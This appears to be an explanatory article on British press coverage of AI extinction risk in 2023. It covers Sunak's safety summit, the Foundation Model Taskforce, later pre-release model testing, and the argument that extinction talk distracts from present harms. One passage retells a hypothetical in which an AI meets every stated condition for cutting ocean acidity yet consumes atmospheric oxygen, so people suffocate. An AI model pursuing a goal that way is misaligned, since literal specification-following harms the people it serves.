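# The Guardian on AI risk in June 2023: Sunak's summit plan and the "distraction" debate

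## What led up to June 2023, and how British newspapers reported AI risk

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, announced that the country would host a global summit on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). At the time, people were arguing publicly about which of AI's dangers mattered most. Many AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies were warning of extinction risk, the risk that AI causes the end of humanity, which most people in this debate call "existential risk". Critics pointed instead to present harms, damage that people attribute to AI systems already in use, such as bias, disinformation, surveillance, wrongful arrests and job losses. Many of those critics also made the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms.

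The Guardian, a centre-left British daily newspaper, reported the warnings and printed some of the criticism. This account of its coverage relies on secondary sources because the Guardian's own articles were not available.

Two technical terms recur in the debate. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system, trained on massive data sets, that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind the chatbot ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. The definition in the UK government's *Matt Clifford*, a web page named after the adviser who wrote it, covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

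### From ChatGPT to the Statement on AI Risk

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to gather users' feedback. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

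The letter also covered harms short of extinction. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs before it asked whether people should build minds that might replace them. It called for watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Its first footnote cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bender soon became one of the sharpest critics of talk about extinction.

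At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* reported that he regretted his work and thought chatbots might soon be more intelligent than people. He also said that he was 75 and it was time to retire. He denied that he had left in order to attack Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly".

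Sunak's government had so far been mostly upbeat about AI. In March it had proposed five principles for regulating AI under an "adaptable" plan, and in April it had announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. On 24 May Sunak and his science secretary, Chloe Smith, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". According to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, this was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged an existential threat from AI. The taskforce's purpose was still mixed. Silicon UK described it as a body for developing foundation models, while under the joint statement it would work on both public services and safety.

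Six days later, on 30 May, the same three companies' chief executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It read: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center's *Statement on AI Risk* page gives its purpose as making severe risks easier to discuss and showing how many experts took them seriously. The signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). The brevity brought in a wide range of people but left open what they wanted governments to do.

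Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed by that day. The first names on the list were Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. No leader of Meta had signed either.

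In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said governments had to deal with immediate problems as well as the risk of extinction, and he named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment. Newspapers quoted the 22-word statement, which mentions none of these problems. The Guardian ran its report, by Abdul (2023), the same day under the headline *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts*.

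### Matt Clifford's two years

The next headlines came from an interview that Matt Clifford, a Downing Street adviser, gave to TalkTV on Monday 5 June. Clifford had founded Entrepreneurs First and joined Sunak's AI effort in 2023, according to UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister’s AI advisor* (2025). He was advising on the taskforce. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), a news agency report, has the fullest quotations.

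Clifford said that people could already use AI to devise new biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and that the models he expected in two years' time could pose threats that would "kill many humans – not all humans". He treated extinction as a separate risk that would arise if people created an intelligence greater than their own. He put a two-year timescale for that at the "bullish end of the spectrum". Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said, "I think it is not zero."

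Editors put the two-year figure and the killing in their headlines. The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser* is typical, and The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023) is similar. The trade site Verdict, in *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser*, told readers that society might have just two years to save the world. It also changed Clifford's "not zero" to "zero", reversing his answer.

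Clifford then objected that the two-year headlines did not reflect his views, according to the engineering institution IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk*. On Twitter, as quoted by Verdict, he maintained that short-term and long-term risks were real and urgent, but added that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". His complaint seems partly fair. The papers had quoted him accurately, and he had said something alarming, but he was describing what future systems might make possible, not predicting mass deaths by 2025. By cutting "not all humans", the headline writers also made a remark about weapons sound like another warning of extinction, like the Statement on AI Risk.

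The government's response was cooler. The National reported that Sunak's spokesman told reporters ministers were "not complacent" about the risks but saw significant opportunities. Paul Scully, the technology minister, warned a conference on 6 June against talking only about a "Terminator-style scenario". According to The Independent, he was worried that people would overlook AI's benefits for medicine and the climate. This concern differs from the distraction argument, though the two can sound alike.

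That week The Guardian interviewed Lucy Powell, Labour's shadow digital secretary, who said developers should need a licence to build advanced AI models, much as they would for medicines or nuclear power. The Irish Times and The Independent both repeated her proposal further down in their reports on Clifford.

### Who had been warning, and in which papers

None of this was new to British readers. On 8 June, while the Clifford story was still running, the language scholar Brigitte Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis for articles that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk". She did this for *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog. She found more than 2,000 articles in English since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017. About 200 came from UK newspapers. The earliest of these, from the *Daily Telegraph* in October 2007,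 was about a television series by the physicist Michio Kaku.

Nerlich's survey mainly traces who was quoted. The futurist Ray Kurzweil appears in 2007 and then drops out, while Bostrom, another guest on Kaku's series, keeps appearing for the next sixteen years. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees and two colleagues set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. Stephen Hawking was prominent from 2014 and Elon Musk from 2015. Hinton and Altman became prominent only in 2023. For most of the period, the people warning of extinction in British newspapers were philosophers, physicists and one entrepreneur, and the heads of AI companies joined them late.

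Nerlich cites five Guardian pieces, which take different views of AI risk. In January 2015 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt argued that fairly stupid programs running at sufficient scale could be an existential risk, even without any capacity for reflection. She calls him a "lone voice" amid growing alarm. A 2016 profile of Bostrom dwelt on his image of humanity as children playing with a bomb. In 2017 the Guardian reported a call by Musk and 115 other specialists to ban autonomous weapons, but noted that many thought AI's destructive potential was distant. In April 2020 it introduced readers to Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who considered AI a greater danger than climate change. The fifth piece is the report on the Statement.

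Five articles in eight years, picked by one blogger to tell a story, cannot show how the Guardian covered AI overall. The search also depends on one phrase, so it misses articles that use only words like "extinction" or "doomsday", and it can include articles in which the existential risk is something other than AI.

### Counting headlines

For *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (2023), Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins collected 671 UK headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023, 97 of them from the Guardian. They derived six themes from reading the headlines, without setting categories in advance, and assigned each headline to one theme. The monthly number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

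| Theme | All papers (671) | The Guardian (97) |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 (37%) | 31 (32%) |
| Explanation or information | 173 (26%) | 36 (37%) |
| Positive capabilities | 89 (13%) | 5 (5%) |
| Negative capabilities | 77 (11%) | 14 (14%) |
| Journalist's experiment | 28 (4%) | 6 (6%) |
| Humour | 24 (4%) | 5 (5%) |
| Unclassified | 32 (5%) | 0 |

The Guardian had a slightly smaller share of danger headlines than the press as a whole, and a much smaller share than The Times (47%) and the Daily Star (50%). It also had the smallest share of good-news headlines in the sample. Roe and Perkins suggest that left-leaning papers like the Guardian gravitated towards ethical problems, citing its "negative capabilities" headlines. The evidence for this is weak, since the Independent (19%) and the right-wing Daily Mail (23%, from a small sample) both had higher shares in that category.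 Their broader conclusion, that political leaning made little difference, fits the data better.

The 37% of headlines in the "impending danger" group covers more than extinction. The group includes Musk's warning of "annihilation" and a *Daily Mail* headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. "Negative capabilities" covers errors and misuse, such as a chatbot's false claim that a mayor had gone to jail for bribery. Because extinction and job losses are in the same category, the figures can't show whether extinction crowded out present harms. Headlines are also a poor guide to the articles beneath them, and the two researchers sorted them using their own judgement.

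For her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-fi-pilled male myth-making* (2025), Andrea Horváthová searched UK newspapers from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 for articles that paired AI with words such as "extinction", "apocalypse" or "superintelligence". She cut 423 results to 196 relevant articles in 33 newspapers. The Guardian published 30 of them, just behind the Daily Mail with 32 and The Independent with 31. She defined the theme of AI extinction risk broadly enough to include autonomous weapons.

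Most of the 196 articles mentioned the risk only in passing. This is probably Horváthová's most useful finding because it draws on the whole collection, though she gives no exact count. It also complicates the distraction argument. In the articles she read closely, journalists often quoted a famous person on the end of humanity and then moved on to jobs, disinformation or competition with China. Mentioning extinction may therefore have led readers to coverage of present harms.

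Her close reading covered only five articles. She used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording reflects and reinforces power, and found alarmist language, treatment of AI as if it had a will of its own, and heavy reliance on men from the technology industry. The one Guardian article was an opinion piece of 15 May by the novelist and essayist Stephen Marche, who dismissed the apocalypse as a distraction and thought that talk of doom was advertising for technology companies. Among the five articles' writers, only Marche seriously questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. But she notes that he too ended by calling AI an "alien" that its own engineers do not fully understand.

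Horváthová states openly that she is left-wing, that she doubts the media's independence from corporate and government power, and that she chose the subject because she had already noticed newspapers dwelling on distant apocalypses. Her evidence is five texts, one of them an opinion column. That is too little to support her conclusions about "UK news media", and it shows very little about the Guardian's news reporting.

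Both samples end on 30 May, so they include at most the first reports of the Statement and miss Clifford's interview and everything Sunak announced in June. The evidence about coverage in those weeks is mostly impressions. The *Fortune* journalist David Meyer (2023) gave one on 7 June in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*. He had just heard Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, accuse the doomsayers of diverting attention from surveillance and bias, and he judged that the people she was attacking "currently command the public A.I. narrative".

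## What Sunak announced: the summit, the speech and the taskforce

Two days after Clifford's interview, Sunak's officials announced the summit during his trip to Washington to meet President Joe Biden. Over the next eleven days, Sunak described the summit to reporters at the White House, set out a wider plan that included it in a London speech, and appointed a chair for the taskforce. The documents from those four dates suggest that the government had not quite settled what either the summit or the taskforce was for.

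### 7 and 8 June: Washington

On 7 June, the UK government announced that the summit would take place in the autumn, in a press release titled *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. In its opening summary, the government promised that "key countries, leading tech companies and researchers" would come to Britain to "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". It cited the week-old Statement on AI Risk as a warning from leading experts.

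Officials gave no date for the summit, according to Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), a Reuters report, and named no venue. They did not explain what a safety measure was or whether anyone would have to follow one.

The government did not name the key countries. Hughes (2023), in *Sunak announces UK will host AI summit ahead of talks with Biden*, reported that Downing Street spoke of "like-minded countries". Asked whether this meant an alliance against China and Russia, Sunak's spokesman said no, and that the aim was to understand a technology that was developing perhaps faster than its creators had expected. His answer left open whether China would be invited. Charities and campaign groups were also missing from the list of participants, and the release mentions "civil society" only in a quotation from Demis Hassabis of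 Google DeepMind.

Biden and Sunak held a joint news conference the next day, transcribed in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). Laura Barrón-López of PBS asked Sunak how the two countries would protect elections from AI-generated disinformation, and how regulating AI would differ from the world's efforts so far on climate change, "another existential threat". Sunak answered the second question and did not mention elections or disinformation.

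She seems to have meant climate diplomacy as a discouraging precedent, but Sunak used it as a model. He said countries worked together at COP, the annual United Nations climate conference, to cut emissions, raise money and share research, and that AI needed the "same spirit of urgency". The comparison is loose, because governments go to COP as parties to a treaty and there was no treaty on AI.

In the same answer, Sunak praised an essay on AI's benefits that "one of your leading venture capitalists" had just published. He did not name the writer, but it was almost certainly Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, dated Andreessen's manifesto of nearly 7,000 words to Tuesday 6 June. Sunak said the essay had come out "yesterday", which is off by one day, but the subject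 and the author's profession fit.

Andreessen was an odd person for the host of a safety summit to cite, because his essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, argued that AI does not threaten humanity. According to his firm's summary of a podcast about the essay, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he thought fears of existential catastrophe were misplaced and wanted open markets, rather than regulation, to shape AI's future. Sunak cited him only on the benefits of AI, and moments later said that the letter from AI's leaders had shown the need to "work urgently".

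Biden raised AI himself while answering a BBC question about trade. "We're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall," he said, referring to the effort to bring a group of nations together on the problem. A little later he said "help lead". The endorsement was warm, and the British government quoted it ten days later, but Biden did not commit the United States to anything the summit might decide.

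### 12 June: the speech at London Tech Week

The following Monday, Sunak (2023) addressed technology companies in *PM London Tech Week speech*. Most of the speech was a pitch for investment, and he presented safety as part of it, saying that leading on AI "also means leading on AI safety". He mentioned risks ranging from threats to "our values and freedoms" to "the most extreme risks of all", but did not name any present harm.

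His plan had three parts. The first was safety research at home, through the taskforce. With its £100 million, he said, Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". The second was cooperation abroad, where he repeated the summit announcement and the comparison to COP. In the line that newspapers remembered, he said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation", but he announced no regulation. The third part was to use AI in public services, so that teachers would spend less time planning lessons and patients would get quicker diagnoses. He called all this "our strategy for safe AI", though the third part was about adopting AI.

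Sunak's most concrete news was that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He said this would help the government build better evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it can go wrong. The companies could keep this promise by giving either kind of access. Early access suggests that testers see a model before the public does, but a company could give priority access by letting the government use a model first on launch day. Sunak did not specify which models the promise covered, how long the testers would have, or what would happen if they found something alarming. Tech Monitor took it to mean early, pre-release versions of any new model, which went further than Sunak's wording.

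Chloe Smith, the science secretary, announced £54 million for other AI projects the same week, according to Computer Weekly's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Of this, £31 million would support research based at the University of Southampton on responsible AI and its effects on society. This research is closer to what the critics were asking for, but Sunak did not mention it in his speech.

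### 18 June: Ian Hogarth

On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair in a press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. He had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018 and was a visiting professor at University College London. He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Officials modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had authority to make its own decisions quickly.

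The government did not mention an essay Hogarth had published in the *Financial Times* in April. In it, he argued that companies should slow the race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) reproduces part of the essay. Hogarth called the most powerful version "God-like AI" and thought it could bring about the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race".

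To show how, Hogarth borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks an advanced AI to make the oceans less acidic and specifies that the by-products must not be toxic or harm fish. The AI invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People suffocate because nobody thought to include oxygen in the conditions. Hogarth wanted companies to spend more on alignment, the research that tries to prevent such failures, and to accept some government oversight.

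He wrote that people who shared his worries saw "two paths to disaster", one of which was already harming specific groups of people. But the essay was mainly about the other path, and Sunak had now put a man who publicly feared human extinction in charge of £100 million.

Tech Monitor reported that Hogarth had also invested in more than 50 AI start-ups through Plural. In notes to the release, officials said he had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. The measures would apply from his first day, with regular checks afterwards.

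### How the wording changed

| Date | The taskforce | The summit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | To "help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI" | To "agree safety measures" |
| 12 June | £100 million, counted as AI safety funding | To unite countries, as COP does on climate |
| 18 June | To "lead vital AI safety research" | To "explore an assessment of the risks" |

The government's account of what the taskforce's £100 million was for changed during June, though the money was the same. On 7 June it was for building AI, described as "safe", and getting people to use it. Five days later Sunak counted all of it as safety spending, and his claim to outspend every other government depended on that. By 18 June safety research came first, but the same release also described the taskforce as building "UK capabilities in foundation models", and Smith talked about delivering growth. It is hard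 to tell how much of the money was redirected to safety.

The summit's aim seems to have shrunk from agreeing on measures to exploring an assessment, though by less than those phrases suggest. The promise to agree on measures was in the summary of the 7 June release, the part journalists were most likely to read. Below the summary, officials had already used weaker language, writing that the summit would "consider" the risks and "discuss" how to reduce them. The 18 June release left out the promise, but in it officials also hoped that countries would "work towards" shared safety standards.

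### Doubts about the plan

Sunak faced the first objection on the opening day of his trip. The United States and the European Union were both considering how to act, and it was unclear what a mid-sized country could add. "That mid-size country happens to be a global leader in AI," he replied, according to Hughes. He said few Western countries apart from the United States had as much expertise. His officials ranked Britain third, behind the United States and China, and argued that leaving the EU allowed it to act "more quickly and agilely".

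This doesn't address the doubt about Britain's power over AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and a country can have many good researchers without being able to make a foreign company do anything. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, granted that Britain could offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules. But he thought it would have less influence because Britain was outside the larger trading bloc.

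Gill was also uneasy about deference to technology companies. He was writing in November, after Sunak had interviewed Elon Musk on Musk's social media platform and left his predictions about the end of work unchallenged. The June documents lend some support to Gill's concern. Besides Sunak, the release of 7 June quotes five people, all of whom worked for technology companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty, a British AI firm. Sunak told Sky News that week, in his defence, that he had brought the companies together "to talk about the right guardrails". He had a practical reason to work with them, since without new laws he could inspect their models only with their permission, but that does not explain why the release quoted nobody else.

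The government argued that Hogarth's commercial experience and connections helped qualify him for the job, and that selling some of his investments would deal with any conflict of interest. The sales dealt with the most obvious conflict, but they covered only his personal holdings in two kinds of company, and many start-ups build products on other firms' foundation models. Officials said they would address each potential conflict but did not list the conflicts in the release, so outsiders could not judge how well the arrangement worked.

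### The summits after June 2023

Tech Monitor had reported in June that the summit would be delayed until the winter. Sunak held it on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, attended. China also took part, so the summit went well beyond "like-minded countries".

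Gill counted several results besides the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that participants signed. Developers would submit AI models to governments for testing, which is the closest result to the "safety measures" of 7 June. Yoshua Bengio would chair a report on the state of the science, which matches the assessment promised on 18 June. Other countries would host more summits. Gill called the aims narrow but thought the package was close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. He also suspected that British influence had already peaked.

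The summits continued, as Sunak's comparison with COP implied they should, but without a "geographical home". South Korea and France were the next hosts. India followed in 2026 and then handed over to Switzerland, according to ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that the Geneva meeting is due on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss organisers want it to promote AI that is "human-centered, trustworthy, and inclusive", a much broader theme than Sunak's original one.

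### The taskforce and the access pledge

Sunak made the taskforce a permanent AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute now describes itself as a directorate of the science and technology department. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it had received £360 million of government money by May 2026, while its American counterpart was due about $10 million for the year. Sunak's boast about spending was doubtful when he made it, but it has since come true in comparison with the United States. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries, some of which had British help.

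The labs have a mixed record on giving access to their models. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* questioned how well voluntary testing was working. Hogarth, by then chair of the AI Security Institute, replied that companies had agreed to tests before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice", according to China Daily. That spring the institute reported that it had tested one frontier model before its launch and had seen "real engagement" from companies. But a parliamentary committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name them.

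In one case that became public in 2025, Google DeepMind did not give the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it that March, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a summary of reporting by *TIME*. The company told the magazine that it had shared the model with the institute, presumably after the launch. The June 2023 promise of "early or priority access" required so little that, read strictly, the company may have kept it.

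The institute appears to have had better access in other cases. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and Google DeepMind later signed a research agreement with it. In January 2026 a member of parliament, treating it as known that the institute had tested Gemini 3 before release, asked whether four other companies had been as open. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public therefore learns about access mainly when a company or the institute chooses to mention it. In spring 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model.

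In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. The White House reversed its request in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*), after 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

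Those 17 days justified the doubt that reporters had raised with Sunak on his way to see Biden. Britain had probably built the best-funded institute of its kind, but another country could still shut it out with a request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

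On 30 November 2026 the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a promise much like Sunak's. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute will first publish proposed international standards. Burnham also wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks. For now he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but they can decline.

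## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics were making the distraction argument before the Statement on AI Risk appeared. On 15 May 2023, two weeks after Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote in *No need to wait for the future* that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers". They meant recruitment software that favours men, misinformation from chatbots and the water that data centres use for cooling. Critics could then attack the Statement's single sentence, and they had grounds for suspicion because the heads of three leading AI companies had signed it.

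### What the critics said

The Science Media Centre, a British body that supplies journalists with scientists' comments, gathered the first academic responses in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the companies' warnings a "distraction technique". She argued that if people blamed AI for the danger, they would stop holding its developers to account, just as governments were drafting rules. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, worried that the warnings could distract from threats to democracy that some chief executives "do not want to face".

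At RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Costa Rica, Timnit Gebru called the extinction warnings a diversion tactic, Ryan-Mosley (2023) reported in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*. Gebru, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on language models that the pause letter cited, said the people giving the warnings were the same ones who had put large sums into AI companies. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, complained that month that a "sci-fi narrative" was drawing people away from problems they could start working on immediately.

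Meredith Whittaker told the news site Context that doomsday predictions overshadowed harms that researchers had carefully documented, such as racial bias in facial recognition. In the Berlin speech that Meyer heard the same week, she said there was "no evidence A.I. is on the brink of malevolent superintelligence".

Aidan Gomez is a less obvious critic because he runs Cohere, which builds language models. He considered a takeover by superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable, and told the *Financial Times* that debating it was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space", as Fortune (2023) reported.

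In late June the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed the argument in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race each other, which brought technology companies investment and weakened the case for regulating them. They added that it also let a "homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation.

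The most careful version of the argument came out on the same day as the Statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) did not deny that AI might one day wipe out humanity. They asked why the companies had not shut down their data centres if the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors could cause extinction. Most signatories presumably thought the danger was some way off. In that case, the three argued, harms already happening should come first, because people could reduce them now.

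### How the distraction is supposed to happen

These critics describe several different processes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in *Noema* magazine in July 2023, gives the fullest account of the argument. Three of its four authors work at Montreal universities, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. The essay argues that institutions have limited attention, since governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can consider only so many risks. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so public attention tends to gather on one subject. Regulators and researchers who follow that attention to superintelligence will then design rules and projects for it. These leave less time for other problems and may suit them badly.

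Extinction talk sets back work on bias or surveillance only if it takes attention from that work. It could take attention from other subjects instead. Richards and colleagues themselves expected that making extinction a global priority would draw attention from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, and any attention drawn from those would not be lost to work on AI's present harms. The warnings would also have to direct attention to extinction in particular. Someone who hears Hinton's warning may conclude that AI in general matters, and go on to read about facial recognition as well. Researchers have since used survey experiments and attention data to test which of these happens.

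Critics make a similar argument about money. A law professor at the University of Washington argued in Undark that putting speculative risks above immediate harms has "significant opportunity costs". That depends on what the funders would otherwise have done with the money. A donor who cares only about extinction would never have paid for a study of biased hiring software, so that donor's grants take nothing away from such work. Public money such as the taskforce's £100 million is a better example for the critics, since ministers could have spent it on either.

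A third group of critics focused on the companies. Nature's editors thought extinction talk helped companies avoid regulation, while Lazar and colleagues thought the rules that executives were requesting would "further cement their power". These complaints seem to conflict, but they could both be right if the companies wanted few rules for the products they were already selling and, for future models, rules that only large firms could afford to follow. There was some evidence for this. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* pointed out that Sam Altman signed the Statement soon after suggesting that proposed European Union rules on privacy, copyright and police use of AI might force OpenAI to leave Europe.

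Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, has since made the accusation more strongly. He writes that tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research, while AI companies fight it by pointing to a larger danger in the future. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, who repeated the Statement's words in a speech in September 2023, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and then pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked. But his evidence is only a sequence of events, which ordinary lobbying could also explain. To prove his claim, he would need to show that officials weakened a rule on present harms because of extinction talk.

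The companies did not all take one side. Gomez and Agüera y Arcas made the distraction argument while working in the industry, as did Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. Marc Andreessen dismissed extinction risk. If extinction talk was a strategy for protecting AI companies, many people with money or careers in those companies were working against it.

Last, extinction talk could distract from present harms by shaping legislation. Richards and colleagues argue that rules against a rogue superintelligence "necessarily focus on future, hypothetical problems". Lawmakers might, for example, restrict the open release of AI models to stop a dangerous system from spreading. That could make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small companies to compete with large ones. This would count as distraction only if lawmakers passed such rules instead of rules on present harms,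 or if the rules made those harms worse.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a recent academic version of this argument. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. To show that the idea has reached policymakers, they cite von der Leyen's speech and SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harms that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. Neither example shows that lawmakers neglected anything else, and the governor vetoed the bill. Bareis and colleagues also credit Andreessen with helping to bring extinction risk to the centre of American policymaking, which seems inconsistent with his published views.

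### The argument in formal steps

Seven researchers, most of them philosophers, tried to put all this in order in January 2025. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Discussion of extinction risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI; technology executives dominate public debate on policy while advocating self-regulation; AI companies frame the debate around future risks; and political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
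2. If it has those effects, it distracts people from dealing with present harms.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from dealing with present harms.

They ask whether each effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it leads to distraction. Investment, for example, which was one of Nature's complaints, did rise, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that extinction talk caused the rise. A simpler explanation, they say, is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. As for distraction, they reply that extra investment could pay for work on both present and future risks.

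Their second answer is stronger than the third. ChatGPT probably was the main cause of the boom, although talk of all-powerful machines could have added to it once it was under way. Investment could pay for work on present harms, but investors mostly fund AI companies so that they will build and sell more AI, which may add to the harms that critics want to reduce.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". They set it out in a way that makes it easier to reject. Their first premise requires all four effects, so it fails if any one is missing, but a critic of extinction talk needs only one effect that distracts people. Their list also omits the process Richards and colleagues describe, in which people copy each other's attention. They address it only in general terms under the second premise, where they say that attention is not always zero-sum,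 meaning that one subject can gain attention without another losing it. For evidence they rely heavily on a single blog post.

They concede that some distraction is possible. Someone worried about bias might work on cleaning a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this ineffective.

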